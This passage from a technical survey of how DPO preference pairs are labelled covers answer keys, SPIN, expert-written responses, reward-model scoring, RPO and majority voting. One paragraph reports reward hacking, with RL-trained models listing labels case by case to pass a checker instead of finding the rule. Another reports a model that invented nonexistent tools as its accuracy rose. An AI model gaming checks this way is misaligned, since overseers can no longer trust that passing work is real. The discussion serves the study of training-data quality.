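The problem grows as the answer gets easier to guess. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, and eight samples give a usable pair 90% of the time. The chosen responses in those pairs are no better than the rejected ones. Lanchantin and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions because a model can pick an option without useful reasoning, and proofs because they have no final answer to match.

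Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, labelled pairs by a yes-or-no verdict, the easiest answer format to guess. Their model judges whether an AI agent's tap or swipe on a phone was a useful step, using screenshots taken before and after it. Each response gives what had to be true beforehand, what the action should have changed, an explanation and the verdict. To build preference pairs, they sampled five responses for each of 880 actions and compared only the verdict with a human-audited label. They discarded badly formatted and truncated responses, and made at most two pairs per action. This produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 of the actions gave none.

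DPO trained the model on all four parts, which consist almost entirely of explanation that nobody had scored. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that correct verdicts do not guarantee correct explanations. The explanations matter because, when the verdict is "no", part of the explanation goes back to the agent as advice for its next move. The trained model did help agents complete more tasks, which suggests that many of its explanations were good enough to act on. But Guo and colleagues never scored the explanations separately, so they can't say whether DPO made them better or worse.

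Models trained with reinforcement learning have exploited this gap. In a logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi discuss, models had to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the predicted labels. One trained model listed labels case by case, without finding any rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stored set of pairs can contain the same shortcut if the sampled responses already use it.

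A right answer also gives no information about behaviour outside the task. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the school maths problems that NVIDIA also used. As its accuracy steadily rose, the model more often invented tools, such as a nonexistent clock function, when a question needed a tool it didn't have. The study used live rewards, so the result may not carry over to DPO, but a maths answer key would not detect the change in either case.

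### A human-written response as the chosen one

The best-known method of this kind is SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). It turns an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, with one good response per prompt, into preference pairs. The current model writes a response to each prompt, which is labelled as rejected, and the dataset's response is labelled as chosen. The model then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. After each round, the trained model becomes the reference model and writes the rejected responses for the next round.

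Using the dataset's human-written response as the chosen one and the model's response as the rejected one needs no verifier, reward model or extra annotation, and every prompt yields a pair. The method is most useful when the dataset's responses are much better than the model's. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones. Having experts write the chosen responses is one way to get better ones than the model can produce.

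SPIN always labels the human-written response as the better one, even when the model's response is better. This rule would have mislabelled many pairs in OpenAI's summarisation work, where labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones. The original SPIN paper acknowledges that a fixed set of human responses puts a ceiling on the model's performance. The rule makes more label errors as the model approaches that ceiling.

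Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that training also becomes unstable when the model's responses are close to the human ones. In the extreme case, where the model reproduces the human response word for word, the two implicit rewards in the DPO loss are equal whatever the policy does, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the pair provides no gradient. Their variant adds a third response, which the model wrote before any SPIN training, and also trains the policy to prefer the current response to this older one. This comparison remains informative even when the current response matches the human one.

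### A dataset with expert-written chosen responses

In a more careful version, people reject the model's response before they replace it. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) worked for about a year with seven specialists in Islamic ethics, theology and law. The specialists put questions to three models at a time and marked each response as great, acceptable or unacceptable. When a model failed, they wrote a better response. Experts wrote the chosen response in 91% of the resulting 5,386 pairs. In the rest, the chosen response was a model's response that an expert had accepted.

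These labels are safer than SPIN's, because an expert had judged every rejected response to be inadequate. "Expert-authored" is a loose description, though. The experts could edit a model's draft instead of writing from scratch, and a language model then corrected the grammar and style of the finished responses and translated them between Arabic and English. The chosen responses also have little variety, with only 2,357 different ones, each appearing in about 2.3 pairs on average.

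Sencar and colleagues tested the data on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three of the experts compared responses to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote them. When expert-curated responses were added to supervised fine-tuning, the experts preferred the new model in 51% of judgements and the old one in 14%. When the preference pairs were added as well, the split was 28% to 21%, which was not a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence against the pairs, because they made up less than 3% of the DPO data and their chosen responses were mostly ones the model had already learned to imitate. Two of the three experts also saw some new failures after the pairs were added, on prompts where the model without them had done well.

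### Whether the policy learns quality or authorship

If a person wrote every chosen response and a model wrote every rejected one, any feature that distinguishes human from machine writing predicts the label perfectly. The policy could lower its loss by learning sentence length, punctuation or favourite phrases, and learn little about which answer is better. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference datasets by where their responses come from, has a category for datasets like this, in which one source is always chosen over the other. The OLMo 3 pairs described earlier, with a large Qwen model always chosen over a small one, also fall into this category.

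This worry nearly describes how SPIN works. Wang and colleagues present it as a game in which one player tries to tell annotated responses from generated ones. As training went on, they found that SPIN gave the annotated responses higher implicit rewards than the generated ones, yet the policy assigned the annotated responses a lower probability. This seems to be the bad outcome, since the model could separate the two kinds of text without becoming more likely to write the better kind. ChatGPT wrote the "annotated" conversations in their UltraChat data, so the contrast was between two machine styles. The shortcut needs only two different authors, even if both are models.

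The most direct comparison is in *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video platform Bilibili, which describes training a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests. The chosen response was either a refusal written by a person or one the model wrote itself when a system prompt told it to refuse, and the rejected responses were of the same sort in both cases. Training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training on its own refusals did not. Li and colleagues think this happened because the model gave the human wording a very low probability, so training had to change the model a lot.

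That explanation is plausible, but their example pair suggests another. The human-written refusal is a stock apology that would fit any question, whereas the self-written one specifically declines to give guidance on creating computer viruses. A model trained on stock apologies might well start giving them in response to any question, whoever wrote them. Li and colleagues don't give refusal rates either, so the size of the effect is unknown.

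*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports DPO training on pairs in which people wrote both responses, so authorship could not predict the label. DPO still widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses in every setting. When DPO started from models that had not been fine-tuned on the human responses, their writing also moved closer to human writing in three of four settings. A policy can therefore sound more human after DPO without having learned the authorship shortcut.

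None of these experiments cleanly separates the two explanations. A proper test would train a policy on pairs where the human response is labelled as preferred to the machine one, then compare the implicit rewards of good machine answers and poor human ones. If the poor human answers scored higher, the policy would have learned to favour human authorship. There is good reason to suspect the shortcut, and some evidence for it, but it remains unconfirmed until someone runs that test.

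It is also avoidable. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained models to argue for Flemish political parties. Gemma 3 rewrote each commitment in a party's manifesto as a conversational answer, which was the chosen response, and wrote an opposing or non-committal answer as the rejected one. The preferred position still came from the human-written manifesto, but the same model wrote both responses.

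Answer-key pairs have the same protection when all the responses come from one model, as they did for Lanchantin and Guo. Sampling from several models, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4 340B, weakens that protection. If one model is right 80% of the time, another is right 30% of the time, and each supplies half of the responses, then pairing a random correct response with a random incorrect one puts the stronger model's response over the weaker one's in 57% of pairs, and the reverse in 6%. The stronger model's style therefore predicts most of the labels, even if every label is correct.

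## Labelling pairs with a reward model's scores

Unlike an answer key, which sorts responses into right and wrong, a reward model gives each response a number, so the developer also has to decide which responses to pair. Suppose the policy writes five responses to the compost prompt, and a reward model scores them 7.1, 6.9, 6.4, 5.8 and 3.2. Any two could form a triplet with the prompt, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response, so there are ten possible pairs. The label on 7.1 against 6.9 could easily be wrong. Pairing 7.1 with 3.2 gives a label that is more likely to be right, but if the worst response is obviously bad, the policy may learn little from the pair.

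### Which two responses to pair

The usual rule is to sample N responses from the policy and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this as conventional practice and notes that five samples per prompt can already bring large gains. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead used the highest-scoring of 16 responses as the chosen one and took the rejected one from a random place in the ranking, which gives a mixture of wide and narrow score gaps.

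Xiao and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt improved the trained policy only up to a point, even though the best of 400 responses should be better than the best of five. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the policy's answers to 805 questions with another model's answers. The policy's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 23.8% before DPO. It rose to 31.9% with two samples per prompt, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, but was lower with 60 (43.0%) and 400 (42.0%).

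To find better pairs, the researchers chose responses by their position in the score distribution instead of by rank. For each prompt, they calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the scores, then picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, for each of four starting models, with 200 samples per prompt. They then repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives the length-controlled win rates from the second experiment.

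| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

A rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean worked best in both columns. Xiao and colleagues consider that position crucial, but a range of positions may work about as well. When the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, every rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean itself gave 48% or 49%, and a one-point difference on 805 questions could be chance. Results were clearly worse when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one or scored nearly as well as the chosen one.

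The researchers also tested positions three and four standard deviations below the mean, and these did about as badly as the lowest response. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 200 responses is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to either position would usually be the lowest one.

For developers with fewer samples, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the highest-scoring of all N responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the rejected response. They treat the lowest of five as an approximation of the response two standard deviations below the mean, although in a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. Win rates under this rule still mostly rose up to 200 samples, which is another reason not to put much weight on the exact position. The gain is modest, however. Using the response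 at two standard deviations as the rejected one gave a win rate of 49.1% with 400 samples, while an earlier team, whose set-up Xiao and colleagues followed, had reported 48.2% with five samples and the conventional rule.

It isn't clear why the lowest-scoring response works so poorly as the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, and they show that the training loss fell furthest on highest-against-lowest pairs without a matching improvement in the policy. Their mathematical argument, that a very large score gap saturates the DPO loss, is less convincing because that loss uses the gap between the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often broken, perhaps cut off or in the wrong language. The policy could then learn to tell it apart from the chosen response without learning what makes compost advice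 good.

### Minimum gaps, and the LLM-jp-4 recipe

When the two responses' scores are close, the label is more likely to be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means only a 55% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring response. Xiao and colleagues also suggest that the policy has trouble learning from two similar responses. Many developers therefore discard pairs whose gap is below a set minimum.

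Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, give a current example, from a report on a family of open Japanese language models. Their scores come from an LLM judge instead of a reward model, but the selection works the same way. For each prompt, the policy writes four responses. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest becomes the rejected one, provided that:

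- the highest score is above 6;
- the gap is at least 2;
- neither final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, measured in tokens.

Here is how these rules would treat four invented sets of responses to the compost prompt.

| Scores | Length ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 7, 5 | 1.2 | Keep the 8 as chosen and the 5 as rejected |
| 9, 9, 8, 8 | 1.1 | Discard, because the gap is only 1 |
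| 6, 5, 3, 2 | 1.1 | Discard, because the best response isn't good enough |
| 9, 7, 6, 4 | 1.8 | Discard, because one answer is 80% longer |

If several responses share the lowest score, the team chooses up to two of them at random, so one prompt can give two triplets. Safety prompts have their own scale from 1 to 5, on which the top score must be above 3 and the gap at least 1. The process produced about 155,000 triplets for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

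The gap rule discards some pairs with real differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had people rate responses on a five-point scale and also compare them directly. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Losing these pairs is probably acceptable when prompts are plentiful. The cap on length ratio is also only a partial safeguard, since a judge that favours long answers can still pick the one that is 40% longer every time.

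The recipe produced fewer triplets when the model reasoned more. LLM-jp-4 can reason at low, medium or high effort before answering. On a set of Japanese school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses gave 2,251 triplets at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. With more reasoning, all four answers were probably right more often, which leaves no gap of 2 between their scores.

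Those maths problems came with final answers, so the NVIDIA routing rule would have sent them to a verifier, but Liu and colleagues used the helpfulness judge for them too. The judge had also generated most of the reasoning and answers in the earlier fine-tuning data, so it was scoring a policy trained to imitate it. The report compares only finished models, so we can't tell from it how much any of the thresholds helped.

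### A loss that uses the size of the gap

DPO treats all pairs that pass a minimum-gap filter the same, whether the gap is 2 or 8. NVIDIA noticed that DPO pushed chosen and rejected responses apart even when the rejected one was only slightly worse, so the policy was unlearning good responses. In the three rounds of training that followed DPO on Nemotron-4 340B, the team tried to use the gap itself.

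The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* calls the new method reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). Write $a$ for the gap between the policy's implicit rewards, and $b$ for the gap between the reward model's scores $r^*$, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ that NVIDIA set to 1:

$$a = \beta\, g(y_c) - \beta\, g(y_r), \qquad b = \eta\,\big(r^*(x,y_c) - r^*(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

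Here $\sigma(b)$ is the probability that the chosen response is better, computed from the score gap, and $\sigma(a)$ is the policy's estimate of that probability. The loss is zero when the two match. If $b$ were infinite, the label would be certain and the formula would reduce to the DPO loss.

Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.2, which gives a target probability of 55%, and another has a gap of 3, which gives 95%. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the policy's implicit reward gap. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

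| Policy's implicit reward gap | DPO, either pair | RPO, score gap 0.2 | RPO, score gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0 |

At the start of training, DPO pushes equally hard on both pairs, while RPO pushes nine times harder on the pair with the wide gap than on the other. DPO keeps pushing to widen the policy's gap, but RPO stops once that gap matches the reward model's and narrows it if the policy overshoots. In effect, RPO assumes a 45% chance of label error for the first pair and 5% for the second, where conservative DPO assumes one error rate for the whole dataset.

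This works only if a score gap corresponds to a probability in this way. NVIDIA trained its reward model to predict human ratings, not the winners of comparisons, so a gap of 3 did not necessarily mean a 95% probability. The scores can also mislabel pairs with ground truth. If the reward model scored a wrong answer to the railcard problem above the right one, $b$ would be negative and the loss would train the policy towards the wrong answer. NVIDIA's description of RPO gives no separate rule for pairs with ground truth.

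### How often the higher score goes to the better response

NVIDIA's reward model scored 0.87 on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, against 0.54 for an LLM judge. According to Lambert and colleagues, only 37 of the 456 pairs in that category are chat answers with similar ratings. The rest come from LLMBar, a test for LLM judges, and consist of 100 ordinary comparisons and 319 adversarial pairs. In many of the adversarial pairs, the rejected response is well written but answers a slightly different prompt. For the compost prompt, it might be a polished guide to buying compost at a garden centre.

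LLMBar's adversarial pairs are designed to fool LLM judges, so this was an unfavourable test for one. The judge that scored 0.54 was also weak for its time. In the same NVIDIA report, commercial language models score between 60% (Claude 3 Opus) and 81% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) on Chat-Hard. The reward model still beat them all, but its lead over the best LLM judge was about 6 points rather than 33. A preference pipeline also rarely has to detect an answer to the wrong question, because its models all respond to the same prompt.

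The same reward model did much worse on the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark that Frick and colleagues introduced. Its main dataset has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. More than 6,000 people cast these votes, on their own prompts and in over 121 languages. Excluding ties, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward agreed with 59.3% of the votes, slightly less than the 59.8% for a rule that always picks the longer answer.

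PPE also has pairs with ground truth. For these, Frick and colleagues took questions with a verifier, sampled many responses from a single model, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The table compares four judges on all three tests, with Chat-Hard scores from Wang and colleagues. Guessing would score 50% on each test.

| Judge | Chat-Hard | Individual human votes | Correct against incorrect |
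|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 91.4% | 56.6% | 56% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (reward model) | 87.1% | 59.3% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 74.0% | 67.3% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (LLM judge) | 70.2% | 64.3% | 63% |

The reward models score much higher than the LLM judges on Chat-Hard but lower on the other two tests. Skywork's has the highest score in the first column and the lowest in the other two. Athene-RM-70B did better on the votes, though. It agreed with 66.6% of them, close to the 67.7% for GPT-4o, the best single LLM judge. The LLM judges' results also depend on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the correctness pairs dropped from 68% to 59% with a different judging prompt.

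### How much of the gap is noise in the votes

Part of the difference between 87% and 59% comes from the labels in the tests. People verified the RewardBench pairs, and there is a definite reason why one response is better. A Chatbot Arena label is one person's vote, and another person might have voted the other way.

To see how this lowers the ceiling, suppose that the better response wins a vote with probability $v$, and that a judge identifies it with probability $p$. If their mistakes are independent, the judge agrees with the vote with probability

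$$pv + (1-p)(1-v)$$

A perfect judge agrees with human votes only $v$ of the time. Nobody knows $v$ for Chatbot Arena, but a rough guide is that the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people would agree at that rate if each picked the better response 84% of the time and their mistakes were independent. If $v$ is 84%, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's 59.3% agreement implies that it picked the better response about 64% of the time, and Claude's 67.3% implies about 75%. Visitors to a website are probably less consistent than trained contractors, which would raise both estimates. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older sets of human preferences at only 60% to 70%.

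Better labels cost more. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare most pairs. They dropped 10% of the tasks because the annotators disagreed too much, and another 22% of the samples because the average preference rounded to zero. A single annotator would have picked a winner for each of those pairs unless they called a tie.

However, noise can't explain why the LLM judges overtook the reward models, because it affects every judge scored on the same votes. It also can't explain why Nemotron-4-340B-Reward got only 61% of the correctness pairs right, because a verifier labelled those pairs. The reward model's accuracy was 70% on general knowledge questions, 65% on competition maths and 49% on short Python programs. If a pipeline used it to label Python problems without tests, as NVIDIA's may have done, many of the labels could have been little better than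 random.

The human votes are noisy but may be the more useful test. When Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models, the reward models' accuracy on the votes was the best predictor of which policies people would like, while higher RewardBench scores tended to go with policies people liked less.

### Where reward models and LLM judges stand now

These 2024 results are out of date as a guide to which kind of judge to use. Stanford researchers now class the original RewardBench as saturated in the *RewardBench* entry of AIMS's benchmark database. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), gives a judge four responses to each prompt, usually only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In June 2025, the best LLM judge and the best reward model scored almost the same but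 had different strengths.

| RewardBench 2 category | Gemini 2.5 Flash (LLM judge) | QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 65.7 | 78.5 |
| Precise instructions | 55.3 | 37.2 |
| Maths | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| Staying on topic | 86.7 | 95.4 |
| Equally good answers | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| **Average** | **77.2** | **76.7** |

The reward model still leads in the on-topic category, the successor to Chat-Hard. The LLM judge's biggest leads are in maths and in instructions such as avoiding the letter u, the tasks where a verifier is most often available. Neither judge is close to a verifier on these instructions. The reward model picks the right response little more than a third of the time, while a short program can check for the letter u almost perfectly.

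Scores vary more between individual models than between the two types. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the leading LLM judge, averaged only 67.7 and scored 53 in maths. The category for equally good answers has prompts such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and both well above a wrong answer. A reward model that scores "red" and "green" far apart will produce confident labels for pairs in which neither answer is better.

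Researchers still use RewardBench 2, including for LLM judges in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), but the best recent results are spread across other tests. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* (ICLR 2026) describes small Bradley–Terry reward models for text, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that achieved the top results on seven benchmarks. They also beat generative reward models, the kind that NVIDIA now uses for open-ended prompts. Their performance came mainly from their training data, 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had filtered together. The earlier HelpSteer2 work also suggests that better data improves reward models. Llama-3-70B reward models trained on older preference datasets scored no more than 60% on Chat-Hard, while one trained on the cleaner HelpSteer2 data scored above 80%.

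Large language models lead on newer kinds of task. *OSReward* (2026), a July test of judging whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, describes 90% accuracy as a common minimum for use in training. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 just behind and the best open models within 4 points. Model judges do worse on responses that mix text and images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs on which human experts strongly agreed. People got more than 90% of these pairs right, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66% to 75%, so noisy human labels are not the main obstacle there.

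### Picking the highest score also picks errors

A benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy on pairs that somebody else selected. A pipeline selects pairs using the reward model's own scores, so errors in those scores also affect which pairs are selected.

Suppose each response has a true quality $q$, and the reward model adds an error $e$, so the score is $s = q + e$. Both are measured from their average, follow bell curves and are independent. A response can get the top score because it is very good, because the reward model overrated it, or through some of each. The expected quality of a response, given its score, is

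$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If these are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's expected lead over the average response is error. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. The share is therefore the same for the best of five and the best of 100, although the lead itself grows. The table measures it in standard deviations of true quality.

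| Samples | Winner's lead in score | Part due to quality | Part due to error | Chance that highest against lowest is the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 92% |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 99% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 99.9% |

As the last column shows, a reward model that is right on only 75% of random pairs gives the correct order for 92% of highest-against-lowest pairs from five samples, because its errors are less likely to reverse the order of extreme scores. However, the gap between the two scores is twice the true gap. Plain DPO ignores the size of the gap, but RPO trains the policy to match it, including the error. A minimum score for the chosen response has the same problem, because the highest-scoring of four responses tends to be one that the judge overrated.

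Error can easily make up more than half of the winner's lead in score, because responses from a single policy to one prompt are often similar in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is half that of error, error accounts for 80% of the lead, and the reward model ranks only 65% of random pairs correctly.

When the top scores rise as more responses are sampled, this is weak evidence that the responses are getting better, because the top scores would rise even if the scores were pure noise. Xiao and colleagues found such a rise in the average score of the top three responses and took it as confirmation that quality was improving.

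Real scoring errors may not follow a bell curve, in which case the number of samples can matter a great deal. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in 100, perhaps because of a phrase that was common in its training data. The chance of drawing at least one such response is 5% with five samples, 63% with 100, and 98% with 400, so with 400 samples an overrated response would nearly always win. Frick and colleagues saw something like this when they used reward models to choose the best of up to 32 Python programs. Many of the models began to pick worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

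The experiments on reward positions fit this explanation less well. The highest-scored of 400 responses worked well as the chosen response, as long as the rejected response wasn't the lowest-scored one, but it should have worked poorly if overrated responses were the main problem with large samples. The problem in that study was therefore using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one, and errors among the highest scores probably did little harm with that reward model and those prompts.

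### Random errors and errors in one direction

Two reward models can have the same overall accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each labels 1,000 pairs of responses about compost and gets 80% right. In 200 of the pairs, the better response sounds less confident. The first model makes its mistakes at random, while the second always picks the response that sounds more confident, so it mislabels those 200 pairs.

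| | Random errors | Always picks the confident response |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels where the better response is also more confident | 640 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Right labels where the better response is less confident | 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

A policy trained on the first set gets a weakened version of the right lesson. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on some kind of comparison is wrong, and the better response would otherwise always win, the DPO loss is lowest when the gap between implicit rewards is

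$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The gap is 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 1.1 when 25% are wrong and 0.4 when 40% are wrong. Random errors shrink the gap, but it keeps the correct sign as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. More triplets also help, because the errors are unrelated and increasingly cancel out.

In the second set, the label is wrong whenever confidence and quality conflict. The policy can lower its loss by learning to sound confident even if its answers become less accurate, and more triplets from the same reward model would only reinforce this.

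In PPE, for example, Starling-RM-34B agreed with 62.9% of all votes and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward with 59.3%. But when voters preferred the shorter response, Starling agreed only 39% of the time and Nemotron 63%. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would have picked Starling, whose labels would contradict most votes for shorter responses.

Selecting by score makes this worse. In the earlier calculation, half of the winner's lead was error, whatever the number of samples. If the errors are random, they differ from triplet to triplet, and the policy learns nothing consistent from them. If the error is always a preference for confidence, the chosen response is more confident than the rejected one by an average of 1.6 standard deviations with five samples and 3.5 with 100. This difference is in the same direction across the whole dataset. Sampling more responses makes the labels more accurate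 but also increases the difference in confidence.

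## Models trained on each kind of label, compared

Accurate labels are useful only if they lead to a better policy, and they may not. A reward model's errors might cancel out during training, and a perfect verifier might add little on problems the policy already solves. A fair test would keep the prompts, starting model and training method the same and change only how the pairs are labelled. Few experiments with preference pairs do all of this.

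### Three sources of labels for the same maths problems

The closest comparison comes from Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-3 8B on about 6,700 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They started from the base model because Meta might already have trained the instruction-following version on the answers. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and the researchers turned these into pairs in three ways:

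- Gold labels came from the datasets' stored answers, so the chosen response was right and the rejected one was wrong.
- For reward-model labels, they paired the response that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest.
- For majority-vote labels, the chosen response gave the model's most common final answer and the rejected one gave its least common answer.

Majority voting needs neither an answer key nor a judge. Suppose eight responses to the railcard problem give £48 five times, £24 twice and £54 once. A £48 response becomes the chosen response in the pair, and the £54 response becomes the rejected one. This works when the model's wrong answers rarely agree with one another. If the model made the same mistake five times out of eight, the label would be backwards. To guard against this, the researchers dropped problems on which the winning answer got less than half of the votes,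 and raised that minimum in the second round. They also weighted each pair by the difference in votes between its two answers, divided by the total number of votes, which here would be (5 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.5.

All three groups used DPO with an added supervised term, similar to the one NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4. After one round of training, the new model wrote fresh responses for a second round. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 8B. The table gives second-round accuracy when the model writes a single answer using greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token).

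| Source of labels | GSM8K, Llama-3 | MATH, Llama-3 | GSM8K, Llama-3.1 | MATH, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.2% | 14.5% | 43.1% | 15.7% |
| Reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% | 60.0% | 20.7% |
| Majority vote | 63.9% | 19.7% | 64.2% | 23.2% |
| Gold answers | 64.3% | 20.3% | 65.5% | 22.9% |
| Gold answers plus votes | 66.6% | 20.5% | 68.5% | 24.4% |

Models trained on majority-vote labels did about as well as those trained on gold labels throughout, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Models trained on reward-model labels did worse in every column, but the gap varied a lot. On GSM8K, they trailed the models trained on gold labels by 14 points with Llama-3 and by less than 6 with Llama-3.1.

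The last row combines gold labels on the original problems with majority-vote labels on new, model-written problems. The model trained on this combination scores 2 to 3 points higher on GSM8K than the one trained on gold labels alone. Since the new problems nearly doubled the number of pairs, the gain mostly shows that majority voting can extend a dataset beyond problems with known answers.

### How much of the gap came from the labels

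ArmoRM had an advantage in this test, because its developers had trained it on the training sets of both GSM8K and MATH. Its labels would probably have been worse on unfamiliar problems. Prasad and colleagues also tried ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles about who lives in which house. These puzzles were new to ArmoRM. Their solutions aren't public, so the researchers had no gold labels, and they trained on the test puzzles themselves. One round on reward-model labels took Llama-3 8B Instruct from 11.6% of puzzles solved to 11.3%, a loss of three puzzles, though the share of individual cells filled in correctly rose from 39.1% to 42.1%. One round on majority-vote labels raised the share of puzzles solved to 17.0%, and a second to 18.1%.

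As expected, ArmoRM ranked a wrong response above a right one more often than majority voting did on all three datasets. Voting produced more ties, but these did no harm because tied pairs have a weight of zero.

But the groups also trained on different sets of problems. In the first round on MATH, gold labels gave 2,700 pairs and ArmoRM gave 6,400. The starting model was only 14% accurate, so all eight responses to a problem were often wrong, and a gold pair needs a right answer. More than half of ArmoRM's pairs probably compared two wrong answers. Such a pair may still be labelled correctly, since one response may have better working, but it doesn't show the policy a right answer preferred to a wrong one. A cleaner test would have used ArmoRM only on problems that also had gold pairs.

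The effect of weighting is easier to isolate because the researchers also trained on unweighted majority-vote pairs. Without weighting, GSM8K accuracy fell from 63.9% to 62.6%, still far above the 50.1% for reward-model labels. MATH accuracy fell from 19.7% to 18.7%, less than a percentage point above the result for reward-model labels.

Another of their experiments shows how label quality trades off against quantity. They varied the minimum share of votes needed to keep a MATH problem, then checked the resulting pairs against the stored answers. The third column gives the accuracy of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

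| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Accuracy gap within pairs | MATH accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

Dropping nearly three-quarters of the pairs improved the policy because the remaining labels were much better. With only 700 pairs, though, the policy barely exceeded its starting accuracy of 14.5%.

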